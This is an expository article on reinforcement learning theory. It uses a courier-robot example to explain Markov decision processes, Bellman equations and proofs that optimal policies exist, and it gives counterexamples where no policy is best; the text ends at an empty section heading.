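# Optimal policies in reinforcement learning: when they exist, when there are several, and how maximising expected return relates to an agent's goal

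## States, rewards, policies and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents, such as robots or game-playing programs, learn from the results of their own actions. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, which may mean giving up some now to get more later. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is, roughly, one that no other policy beats.

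The central mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), is older than most of the learning methods. Richard Bellman introduced it in 1957 as part of his work on optimal control, the problem of steering a system to maximise or minimise some measure of its behaviour over time. Researchers who studied learning by trial and error adopted the model much later, largely after work by Chris Watkins in 1989.

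### The Markov decision process

At each time step in an MDP, the agent is in some state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and moves to the next state, which may be the same one. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, the reward r(s, a) for taking that action in that state, and a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count. The MDP is finite if it has finitely many states, actions and possible rewards.

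In a small example with two states, a courier robot is either at its depot or at an outpost. From the depot it can make a delivery by road, by ferry or on foot, and each trip ends back at the depot. At the outpost it can return to the depot or stay. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Road | 1 | Depot |
| Depot | Ferry | 2 or 0, with equal chance | Depot |
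| Depot | Walk | 0.9 | Depot |
| Outpost | Return | 0 | Depot |
| Outpost | Stay | 0.5 | Outpost |

No action leads from the depot to the outpost, so the robot is at the outpost only if it starts there.

The ferry's reward is random, but for most purposes one can replace it with its average, ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. According to the course notes for the University of Alberta's *Theoretical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, this requires the average reward to depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. Policies are compared by their expected total reward, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the spread around each average doesn't affect the comparison. The spread can still matter to a learner, which may need many crossings to find out that the ferry's average reward is 1.

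In the courier's world only the ferry's reward is random, but in most MDPs the next state is random too. Sutton and Barto (2018) give an example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. If it searches for cans on a high charge, the charge stays high with some fixed probability and otherwise falls to low. If it searches on a low charge, the battery may run flat, and then someone has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3.

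"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how one describes the state, more than as a claim about the world. If the ferry could run only when it had not run on the previous step, "at the depot" would no longer be an adequate state, because the result of choosing the ferry would depend on whether it had just run. Splitting the depot into two states, one with the ferry available and one without, would fix the model.

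Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's motors and sensors. They also place the calculation of the reward in the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task.

### Policies

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each available action a in each state s. If it puts all the probability on one action in each state, it is deterministic; otherwise it is random. For example, always taking the road at the depot and returning from the outpost is a deterministic policy, while a policy that tosses a coin at the depot to choose between road and ferry is random.

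Both rules depend only on the current state, which makes them stationary. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) defines policies more generally, allowing them to use the whole record of past states, actions and rewards. A courier that takes the road until it has made ten deliveries and walks from then on follows a policy in this wider sense, but not a stationary one. With three choices at the depot and two at the outpost, the courier has 3 × 2 = 6 deterministic stationary policies and infinitely many others.

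A stationary policy covers every state, including any the agent never visits. A courier that starts at the depot will never reach the outpost, but its policy still specifies what to do there.

### Return and discounting

The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes now, as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. (Conventions differ slightly. Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate" and number the reward for the action at time t as t + 1.)

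Discounting has two effects, as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It keeps the return finite when the process never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. A courier that earns 1 on every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and about 0.84 to one that needs 17. When γ = 0, the return includes only the next reward.

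One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends after each step. If the courier service had a 10% chance of closing after every trip, the robot would make ten trips on average, so at a reward of 1 per trip its expected undiscounted total would be 10, the same as before.

A discount factor therefore implies a rough horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps can add at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the return, according to the University of Alberta notes. For γ = 0.9, this bound falls below 0.1 at 44 steps, so the courier's rewards after that have little effect on its return.

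The Alberta notes suggest choosing a value of γ, such as 0.9, by deciding how far ahead one wants to look and working backwards. They use a discounted sum largely because the mathematics is simple, and say that it may not be faithful to the real decision problem. Other objectives include the total reward over a fixed number of steps and the average reward per step. For tasks with a natural end, such as a game of chess, Sutton and Barto add a final state that the agent cannot leave and that yields only zero rewards. The same formula for the return then applies, and γ can equal 1 as long as every game is sure to finish.

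### Value

The same policy can produce different returns because rewards and transitions may be random. The value of a state s under a policy π, written vπ(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s, whether or not π would choose it, and then follows π.

A state's value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward for leaving it. Sutton and Barto give the example of a five-by-five grid in which an agent moves in a random direction at each step, with γ = 0.9. Any move from one special square earns a reward of 10 but takes the agent to the bottom edge of the grid, where it will probably bump into the wall and lose points, so the square's value is only 8.8. A second special square has a reward of 5 but a value of 5.3, because leaving it takes the agent to a better position.

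Adding up an infinite series for every state would be tedious, and there is a shortcut. The return from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking the average of both sides over the agent's choices and the possible next states gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) vπ(s′) ]

The part in square brackets is the action value qπ(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a plus the discounted average value of the next state. The outer sum averages these action values, weighting each by the probability that the policy picks that action.

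Each state has one such equation, and the unknowns are the values. The equations are linear, and for γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. Suppose two sets of values both satisfied them, and let d be the size of their largest disagreement in any state. The rewards are the same and cancel, so the disagreement in that state is γ times an average of the disagreements in the next states, none of which exceeds d. So d is at most γd, which is possible only if d is zero and the two sets are the same. Agarwal and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for action values by essentially this argument.

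### The courier's values

Take first the policy of using the road at the depot and returning from the outpost. The road earns 1 and leads back to the depot, so the depot's equation is

v(depot) = 1 + 0.9 × v(depot).

Moving the last term to the left gives 0.1 × v(depot) = 1, so v(depot) = 10. Returning from the outpost earns nothing and puts the robot at the depot one step later, so v(outpost) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

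If the robot walks instead, the depot's equation becomes v(depot) = 0.9 + 0.9 × v(depot), so v(depot) = 9. The outpost's value is then 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Walking earns only 0.1 less than the road on each trip, but the discounted losses over all trips add up to 1.

The third policy keeps the road at the depot but has the robot stay at the outpost. The depot is still worth 10. At the outpost, v(outpost) = 0.5 + 0.9 × v(outpost), which gives 5.

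| Policy | Value at the depot | Value at the outpost |
|---|---|---|
| Road and return | 10 | 9 |
| Walk and return | 9 | 8.1 |
| Road and stay | 10 | 5 |

Staying gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and returning gives none, but a robot that stays for ever does much worse because it never reaches the depot, where the rewards are better. Action values distinguish the return lost by departing from a policy once from the return lost by doing so every time. Under road and return, the action value of staying at the outpost is 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, because the robot stays for one step and then goes back. It loses 0.4 compared with leaving immediately, whereas staying for ever loses 4. Similarly, walking once from the depot and taking the road ever after is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9.

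Random policies need no new method. Suppose the robot uses the road at the depot and, at the outpost, tosses a fair coin on each step to decide whether to return or stay. Then

v(outpost) = ½ × (0 + 0.9 × 10) + ½ × (0.5 + 0.9 × v(outpost)),

which comes to about 8.64. One might have guessed 7, halfway between the 9 for returning and the 5 for staying. But the robot tosses the coin afresh on every step, so it soon leaves, and the result is much closer to 9.

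A model with thousands of states has too many equations to solve by hand. Murphy describes one method that starts from a guess, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and feeds the result back in until the values settle. Starting from zero, the depot's value under road and return goes to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, and each round removes a tenth of the remaining error.

Road and return has a higher value than walk and return in both states. It has the same value as road and stay at the depot and a higher value at the outpost, but a robot starting at the depot would never experience that difference. We would have to compare road and return with every other policy, including random and history-dependent ones, before calling it optimal.

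All this arithmetic relied on knowing the courier's table of rules. Reinforcement learning uses experience to look for good policies, often without such a model. In one example from Jamieson's *Statistical RL*, nobody knows beforehand how a patient's condition will change under drug A or drug B, so the learner has to find out from what happens to patients who receive them.

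## Defining an optimal policy and proving that one exists

A policy π has a value vπ(s) in each state s, so two policies are usually compared state by state. A policy π is at least as good as a policy π′ (π dominates π′) if vπ(s) ≥ vπ′(s) in every state s. If π also has a higher value in at least one state, it is better than π′.

Road and return, worth 10 at the depot and 9 at the outpost, is better than both walk and return (9 and 8.1) and road and stay (10 and 5). Walk and return is worth less than road and stay at the depot but more at the outpost, so the ordering does not rank them. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial order. Ogawara (1964) called it a "semi-order" in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*.

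A weighted average of the values over the states would rank every pair, but the ranking would depend on the weights. Walk and return ranks above road and stay if both states have equal weight, and below it if the depot has more than about three quarters of the weight. Neither ranks above road and return under any choice of weights.

### Maximal and greatest policies

With a partial order, "the best policy" can mean two things. A policy is maximal if no other policy is better. A policy is greatest if it is at least as good as every other policy. Every greatest policy is maximal, but not every maximal policy is greatest.

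Suppose the courier's manufacturer offered only two programs, "walk and return" and "road and stay". Both would be maximal, but neither would be greatest, because the highest available values would be 10 at the depot and 8.1 at the outpost, and no single program would achieve both. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) makes the same point in a much more general setting, where a best attainable bound on the values can exist even though no policy reaches it.

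In reinforcement learning, a policy is optimal if it is greatest, meaning that no other policy has a higher value in any state. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) and *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space* (2025) also define "optimal" as greatest, for a wider class of decision problems. Whether an optimal policy exists depends on which policies are available. According to Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, there is a policy that is best in every state if the agent can represent every possible policy, but usually not if it can represent only some of them.

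### Optimal from one start or from every start

For a courier that starts at the depot, road and stay is as good as road and return. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, has separate terms for the two standards involved. He calls a policy "optimal" if it has the highest expected return for a given distribution of starting states, and "uniformly optimal" if it does so for all such distributions at once. Road and stay is a start-state optimal policy from the depot, but it is not uniformly optimal. (Below, "optimal" on its own means uniformly optimal.)

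If the robot has any chance of starting at the outpost, the two policies differ in average return. If it starts there 1% of the time, road and return is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 9 = 9.99 on average, and road and stay is worth 9.95. In general, if every state has some chance of being the starting state, the same stationary policies are optimal under both standards. Grand-Clément compares uniform optimality to subgame-perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires players to have good plans even for positions that the game never reaches.

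Uniform optimality is a stronger requirement than optimality from a fixed start, but it is often easier to work with. If a stationary policy is not uniformly optimal, there is always some state where changing the action raises that state's value without lowering any other's. A single change may not improve the return from a fixed start, even when the policy is not optimal. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent earns a reward only if it takes the right action in each of two states. If its policy is wrong in both, correcting only one does not raise the return from the start, so an agent that tried one change at a time and looked only at that return would find no improvement.

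### The Bellman optimality equation

Sutton and Barto state in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that every finite MDP has at least one policy that is no worse than any other, but they do not prove it there. The proof for γ below 1 starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy and replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum.

Suppose the agent will act for one more step and then stop, receiving a final payment v(s′) that depends on the state it ends up in. Starting from s, the most it can expect is

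(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ].

The Bellman optimality operator T takes a list of numbers, one for each state, and produces another such list. A list v that T leaves unchanged solves the Bellman optimality equation, v = Tv.

For the courier, the equation has two lines:

v(depot) = max{ 1 + 0.9 × v(depot), 0.9 + 0.9 × v(depot) }

v(outpost) = max{ 0.9 × v(depot), 0.5 + 0.9 × v(outpost) }

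The ferry has the same average reward as the road, so it does not change the first line. In that line, the road is always worth 0.1 more than walking, so v(depot) = 10. Returning is then worth 9 in the second line. Staying for one step and then returning is worth only 8.6, so 9 is a solution. Staying forever is worth 5, which is not a solution because the maximum of 9 and 5 is 9.

In a larger problem, the maximum makes the equations nonlinear. It isn't obvious that they have a solution, that the solution is unique, or that it is the value of any policy.

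### The proof

The argument here follows Grand-Clément's, and begins by showing that T brings any two lists closer together. For all lists u and v,

maxₛ |(Tu)(s) − (Tv)(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |u(s) − v(s)|.

This contraction inequality relies on the fact that the maxima of two functions f and g differ by at most the largest difference between the functions. Flemming (2024) spells this out in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*. Suppose f has the larger maximum and reaches it at x. The maximum of g is at least g(x), so the maxima differ by at most f(x) − g(x).

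Now let f and g be the expression in square brackets as a function of the action, computed with u and v respectively. As with a fixed policy, the rewards cancel in f − g, leaving γ times a weighted average of the differences u(s′) − v(s′). This average can't exceed the largest difference. As a check, take the lists (0, 0) and (10, 9) for the courier, which differ by at most 10. T turns the first into (1, 0.5) and leaves the second unchanged, so the results differ by at most 9.

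By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T leaves exactly one list unchanged. Suppose we apply T repeatedly to any starting list. If the first application changes no entry by more than c, the second changes none by more than γc, the third by more than γ²c, and so on. The changes to any entry after the first k applications add up to at most γᵏc/(1 − γ), which goes to zero as k grows. The lists therefore converge to a limit, v*, which T leaves unchanged. There is no other such list, for the same reason that the Bellman equation for a fixed policy has only one solution.

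We can construct a policy with values v* by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the optimality equation. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many actions. The resulting policy is called greedy with respect to v*. Because its actions attain the maxima, v* also satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for this policy. The only solution of that equation is the policy's value, so the greedy policy has value v*(s) in every state s.

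It remains to show that no rival does better, including rivals that use the whole history or choose at random. Suppose a rival policy has brought the agent to state s after some history. Whatever probabilities it now gives to the actions, the expected next reward plus γ times the expected v* of the next state is an average of the bracketed terms for state s. An average can't exceed the largest term, which is v*(s). So following the rival for one step and then collecting v* is worth at most v*(s). Repeating this for H steps gives

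E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ₋₁ + γᴴv*(sᴴ) ] ≤ v*(s),

where the E denotes the expected value under the rival, and rᴴ₋₁ and sᴴ are the last reward and the state after H steps. As H grows, the final term shrinks to nothing and the rest becomes the rival's value. No policy, then, is worth more than v*(s) in any state, and the greedy policy reaches v*(s) in all of them.

Every finite discounted MDP therefore has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. In the courier example, taking the road and returning is one such policy. A history-dependent policy that takes the road for ten deliveries and walks from then on has a value of about 9.65 at the depot. This is about 0.35 below the optimum, because the policy loses 1 after ten steps and that loss is discounted by 0.9¹⁰.

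### Why memory does not help

Memory is useless here because the probabilities are fixed and the state already contains everything that affects them. The statistician David Blackwell studied a simple version of this in a 1964 paper, whose abstract appears in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica. Someone observes two things, x and y, and then picks an action, and the income depends only on y and the action. Blackwell showed that the choice should sometimes depend on x as well, but that there is no point if x and y come from a known probability distribution.

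Grand-Clément gives an example where memory helps. An agent keeps returning to a state with two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and aims to maximise its expected return in the worse of the two cases. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin on every visit, so it reaches the good state half the time. An agent with memory can toss the coin once, see where it ends up, and choose the good state on every later visit. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is about 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the stationary policy.

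Similarly, an agent that has to learn the courier's rules needs its past experience to find a good policy, even though that policy does not use the past.

### Why one policy can be best everywhere

A stationary policy makes a separate choice for each state, and the robot can combine any action at the depot with any action at the outpost. Taking the road doesn't use up anything the robot would need to return. In Grand-Clément's terms, each entry of the list that T produces depends only on the choice made in the corresponding state.

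The choice made in one state can affect the value of another. If a robot that returns from the outpost switches from walking to taking the road at the depot, the outpost's value rises from 8.1 to 9. But a higher value in one state cannot lower the value of another, because the Bellman equation multiplies the values of later states by γ and by probabilities, which are never negative.

The manufacturer's two programs created a trade-off because one paired the road with staying and the other paired walking with returning. Unknown transition probabilities can also link states. Grand-Clément constructs a problem in which the worst case links two states and no policy is uniformly optimal, even if the agent can use its whole history.

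A policy that remembered its starting state could be best from every state by following whichever plan is best from that start. Grand-Clément uses this construction for problems with unknown probabilities. The theorem for ordinary MDPs is more surprising because a single plan works from every start, so the robot doesn't need to remember where it began.

### Another proof, and a gap in it

Flemming proves existence another way, without measuring distances between lists. He considers chains of policies in which each is at least as good as the one before, and argues that every chain has a policy at least as good as all its members. Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, then guarantees a maximal policy, and he concludes that an optimal policy exists.

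That conclusion doesn't follow immediately, because Flemming defines an optimal policy as one at least as good as every other, while Zorn's lemma provides only a policy that no other beats. The same reasoning would produce one of the manufacturer's two programs, even though neither is optimal.

When all policies are available, maximal and greatest policies are the same. This follows from the chain argument and two results that Flemming proves later in the notes. The first is the policy improvement theorem, by which an agent that takes, in every state, an action with the highest action value under its current policy follows a new policy at least as good as the current one. If the current policy is maximal, the new one cannot be better, so the two have the same values, and these values must then solve the Bellman optimality equation. The second result is that this equation has only one solution,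 so all maximal policies share the values v*. By the chain argument, every policy has a maximal policy at least as good as it, so no policy can exceed v* in any state.

### Value iteration

Applying T repeatedly is also a calculation method called value iteration. Each application, or sweep, updates every state's value once. These are the first sweeps for the courier, starting from values of zero:

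| Sweep | Depot | Outpost, if it returns | Outpost, if it stays | Outpost (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 1.355 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 3.439 | 2.439 | 2.039 | 2.439 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 5.51 | 5.11 | 5.51 |

On the first two sweeps, staying looks better at the outpost. On the third, returning overtakes it, and from the fourth sweep on its estimated value is higher by exactly 0.4. The method finds the right action while the depot's value is still 2.71 instead of 10. The robot only needs to rank the actions correctly, so the values can be far off as long as their errors are similar.

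How soon this happens depends on the initial guess. If we start with 0 for the depot and 100 for the outpost, the high guess for the outpost makes staying look better than returning until the 32nd sweep.

The contraction inequality guarantees that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the method slows down as γ gets closer to 1. Guaranteeing that this error falls to a hundredth of its initial value takes 44 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and 459 when γ = 0.99.

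### When time is limited

After k sweeps starting from values of zero, each entry in the table is also the highest expected discounted return the robot can earn in k steps. The first sweep finds the best action when one step remains. The second uses those values to find the best action when two steps remain, and so on backwards in time.

A courier at the outpost should stay if it has one or two steps left and return if it has three or more. With one step left, returning to the depot earns nothing, because the courier has no time to make a delivery. With two steps left, it could return and make one delivery, worth 0.9 after discounting, but staying twice earns 0.95. No stationary policy is best for every length of time, because the best action depends on the number of steps left as well as the state.

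An optimal policy still exists when the number of steps is finite, and the proof is simpler than for the infinite-horizon problem. We find the best last action in each state, then the best action before it, and so on back to the start. This requires neither a fixed point nor discounting. Without discounting, the courier should still stay with one step left and return with three, but with two steps left both actions are worth 1.

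Including the time in the state makes the rule stationary again. "At the outpost with two steps left" and "at the outpost with three steps left" then count as different states, each with its own action. Grand-Clément does this to apply his results to finite-horizon problems.

### Who proved it

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, and an optimal policy as one that is most advantageous by some criterion fixed in advance. Bellman based his equations on the principle of optimality, which states that whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state. He also recognised that for endless processes, the equations can refer only to a least upper bound until one proves that some policy attains the maximum.

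Three years later Bellman studied when to inspect a machine and replace its parts. The states recorded how many items the machine had produced since each possible source of trouble was last checked. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, used no discounting and showed that, for large N, the best total for N steps grows like N times a constant that is the same for every starting state. He added that the best decisions converge to a "steady-state optimal policy". His theorem requires every decision to give some chance of moving from any state to any other in one step, although he noted that this condition could be relaxed. The courier example does not meet it, since no action leads from the depot to the outpost.

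Ronald Howard treated the discounted problem in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell credited Howard with solving it for finitely many states and actions, then approached the harder undiscounted case by letting the discount factor tend to 1.

Howard's method, policy improvement, computes the value of the current policy, switches each state to the action with the highest action value, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose the courier starts with a policy of walking at the depot and staying at the outpost, which is worth 9 at the depot and 5 at the outpost. Taking the road once and then going back to walking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 at the depot, and returning is worth 8.1 at the outpost. Both are improvements, so after one round the policy is to take the road at the depot and return from the outpost.

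The method considers only stationary policies, and Ogawara explained why this doesn't exclude any better policy when future rewards are discounted. He allowed the decision rule to change from step to step and used a theorem of Blackwell's, which says that if using a rule d for one step and then following a policy is at least as good as following that policy from the start, then using d forever is also at least as good as that policy. Suppose the sequence d₁, d₂, d₃, … is optimal. It is then at least as good as d₂, d₃, …, so by Blackwell's theorem, using d₁ forever is also at least as good as d₂, d₃, …. This comparison still holds if d₁ is added to the start of both sequences, so using d₁ forever is at least as good as the optimal sequence.

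Others also have a reasonable claim to credit for the existence theorem. Naik and colleagues attribute a 1959 proof to Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games, a two-player version of MDPs, already contained the essential result, since an MDP is a stochastic game in which the second player has only one action.

Blackwell's 1965 paper "Discounted Dynamic Programming" extended the theory to infinite sets of states and actions. The proof above can fail in this setting, because with infinitely many actions a state may have no best action for a greedy policy to take. Giving the policy memory does not solve this, since Blackwell reported in 1970, in an abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, that if a problem has any optimal policy, it has a stationary one.

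## What to do when no policy is best

The proof that an optimal policy exists assumed that the discount factor was below 1 and that the agent could follow any policy. It also assumed that the MDP had finitely many states and actions, so the rewards had an upper limit and some action attained each maximum. If any of these conditions fails, every policy may be worse than some other policy, or different policies may be best in different states, with none best in all of them.

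### Infinitely many actions

Suppose the courier's depot offers infinitely many routes, numbered from 1. Route n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n and leads back to the depot. With γ = 0.9, always taking route n is worth 10 − 10/n, which is 9 for route 10, 9.9 for route 100 and 9.99 for route 1,000.

No policy has a value of 10. Every route gives a reward below 1, so the expected reward of every trip is also below 1, even if the robot chooses at random or works its way up the list. But for any policy with a value v below 10, always taking a route numbered above 10/(10 − v) gives a higher value. So 10 is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the policies' values, and some policies come arbitrarily close to it.

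If we replace the maximum with a supremum, the Bellman optimality equation here becomes v = 1 + 0.9v, which still has a solution, v = 10. The next step of the proof, constructing a greedy policy, fails because no route attains the supremum.

### Rewards without an upper limit

Two actions per state are enough to cause trouble if the rewards can grow without limit. Hordijk and Tijms (1972), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, used an endless row of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i the agent can wait, which earns nothing and moves it to state i + 1, or stop, which pays (1 − 1/i)/γⁱ and ends the process. (They wrote the payments as negative costs.)

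An agent that starts in state 1 and stops in state n receives its payment after n − 1 steps, so discounting multiplies the payment by γⁿ⁻¹. All but one of the powers of γ cancel, and the plan is worth (1 − 1/n)/γ. With γ = 0.9, the figures are:

| Where the agent stops | Payment | Value from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| State 10 | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| State 100 | about 37,000 | 1.10 |
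| Nowhere | none | 0 |

Stopping one step later is always slightly better, but never stopping has a value of zero. The supremum of the policies' values is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. No policy reaches it, not even a random one, because a random policy's value is an average of values below the supremum.

Unlike the example with the endless routes, this one has a greedy policy, but that policy is as bad as any can be. The suprema, 1/γⁱ in each state i, solve the Bellman optimality equation, and waiting attains the maximum in every state, so the greedy policy waits for ever. The existence proof relied on the term γᴴv*(sᴴ) tending to zero as the number of steps H grew, but for an agent that starts in state 1 and keeps waiting, this term stays at 1.11.

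Mathematicians already knew that bounded costs guarantee an optimal stationary policy when each state has finitely many actions. In 1965, Cyrus Derman published an example with unbounded costs in which no deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Hordijk and Tijms pointed out that Derman's example does have an optimal policy, a random one whose probabilities change over time and whose expected return is infinite, and they gave their own example in which no policy of any kind is optimal.

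### Infinitely many states and average reward

The next example has bounded rewards, but the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. The example comes from a textbook by Martin Puterman. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020) analyse it in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*. The states again form an endless row, and the agent starts in state 1. In state i it can stay, for a reward of 1 − 1/i, or advance to state i + 1, for no reward.

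A deterministic stationary policy either advances forever, which gives an average of 0, or settles in some state i, which gives an average of 1 − 1/i. None of these policies reaches 1.

An agent with memory can reach a long-run average reward of 1 by staying i times in state i and then advancing. Its rewards are 0, 0, ½, ½, 0, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 0 and so on. By the time it leaves state n, it has earned a total of n(n − 1)/2 in n(n + 3)/2 steps, an average of (n − 1)/(n + 3) per step. This average is 0.69 for n = 10 and 0.96 for n = 100, and it tends to 1 as n grows.

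Here the agent can use randomness instead of memory. Suppose it advances from state i with probability 1/(i + 1) and otherwise stays. It eventually leaves every state, so the state number grows without limit. Its expected reward per step in state i is (i − 1)/(i + 1). This tends to 1 as i grows, and so does the agent's average reward. The policy is stationary, so the example rules out only deterministic stationary policies.

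With discounting, the same row of states has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. For γ = 0.9, the agent should advance to state 4 and stay there, which gives a discounted return of about 5.47 from state 1. Moving on to state 5 would raise each later reward from 0.75 to 0.8, but that doesn't make up for the extra step without reward. Under the average criterion, a delay doesn't lower the average reward, so staying in a later state is always better.

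### States that look the same

Sometimes no policy is best because of the agent's limitations rather than the MDP. Suppose the courier works from one of two depots, North or South, and cannot tell from its sensors which one it is at. Every trip ends at the depot where it began. Taking the road gives a reward of 1 from North and 0 from South, while taking the ferry gives 0 from North and 1 from South.

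A stationary policy is defined by one number, the probability p of taking the road, which applies at both depots. Its value is 10p at North and 10(1 − p) at South. Always taking the road gives values of (10, 0), always taking the ferry gives (0, 10), and tossing a coin gives (5, 5). Any change to p that raises one value lowers the other, so every policy is maximal and none is greatest. If the robot could recognise its depot, it would have a policy worth 10 at both.

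Memory reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the robot still has to guess on the first trip. If it remembers its rewards, it can try the road once and switch to the ferry if the road gives no reward, which gives values of (10, 9). Trying the ferry first gives (9, 10).

In a partially observable MDP, the agent can observe the state only in part. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, used a similar example, with rewards of 100 and −100, to show that such an MDP may have no stationary policy that maximises the value of every state.

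They also showed that confusing two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, two states look alike, but the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves it where it is. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can see its state can get a return of 10. One that always takes the same action gets −8 at best, because it is right at most once and then stays in the state where that action is wrong. Tossing a coin at every step gives an expected return of 0, and alternating between the actions gives at least 8. The differences between these returns grow in proportion to R.

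### Weighting the states

Most large applications of reinforcement learning use function approximation. The agent has too many states for a table, so it computes its actions from a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters. Changing a parameter to improve the agent's choice in one state usually affects its choices in others, much as the robot's single probability applies at both depots. Naik and colleagues conclude that discounted reinforcement learning with function approximation has no optimal policy. They say it isn't an optimisation problem, because it lacks an objective that gives each policy a single score.

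One option is to score each policy by adding up its state values, each weighted by the probability of starting in that state. If the robot starts at North with probability 0.6, a policy's score is 0.6 × 10p + 0.4 × 10(1 − p) = 4 + 2p. Always taking the road is then best, with a score of 6. These scores put all policies in a total order, so any two can be compared.

Singh and colleagues had already rejected these weights because they give the start too much importance in a problem that never ends. Naik and colleagues agree, and add that a long-lived agent may never come near its starting states again. Using other fixed weights would mean giving the agent extra information. A third possibility is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it. Both papers show that the score is then the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so the discount factor no longer affects which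 policy is best. Both recommend maximising average reward instead.

This argument is about which objective to choose. It doesn't show that discounted reinforcement learning can't have an objective, since any distribution of starting states gives every policy a score. That score is the right one for some tasks. For instance, if the courier service may close after any trip, early trips deserve more weight because they are more likely to happen. The objection is stronger for a task that has no end, where the main reason to discount is to keep the sums finite.

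Average reward doesn't always produce a total order either. Naik and colleagues assume conditions that make the long-run average the same from every start, and Singh and colleagues make a similar assumption. The two depots don't meet these conditions, because no route connects them. The robot's average reward is p at North and 1 − p at South, so the depots still conflict and one still has to choose weights.

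### A total order without a best policy

Naik and colleagues also claim that, with an explicit objective, a best representable policy exists however the agent represents its policies. This doesn't follow, because a total order lets us compare any two policies but doesn't guarantee a best one. The courier with endless routes has only one state to consider, so its policies are already in a total order, yet none is best.

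The same thing happens with softmax policies, a common form of function approximation. A softmax policy gives each action a number, called its preference, and chooses the action with probability proportional to e raised to that number. Since e to any power is positive, every action has some chance of being chosen. If the optimal policy is deterministic, a softmax policy can approach it but never equal it.

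Suppose, as in the original example, that the courier chooses between the road and walking. If its preference for the road exceeds its preference for walking by θ, it takes the road with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the depot's value is 9 + p. That value is 9.5 for θ = 0, about 9.88 for θ = 2 and about 9.993 for θ = 5. It keeps rising with θ but never reaches 10. The average reward, 0.9 + 0.1p, likewise never reaches 1, so switching to the average-reward criterion does not help.

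The gap is too small to matter in most applications. But the claim needs a further condition, such as a finite set of policies or a cap on θ. For example, if θ can be at most 5, then θ = 5 is the best policy in the class.

### Conditions that guarantee a best policy

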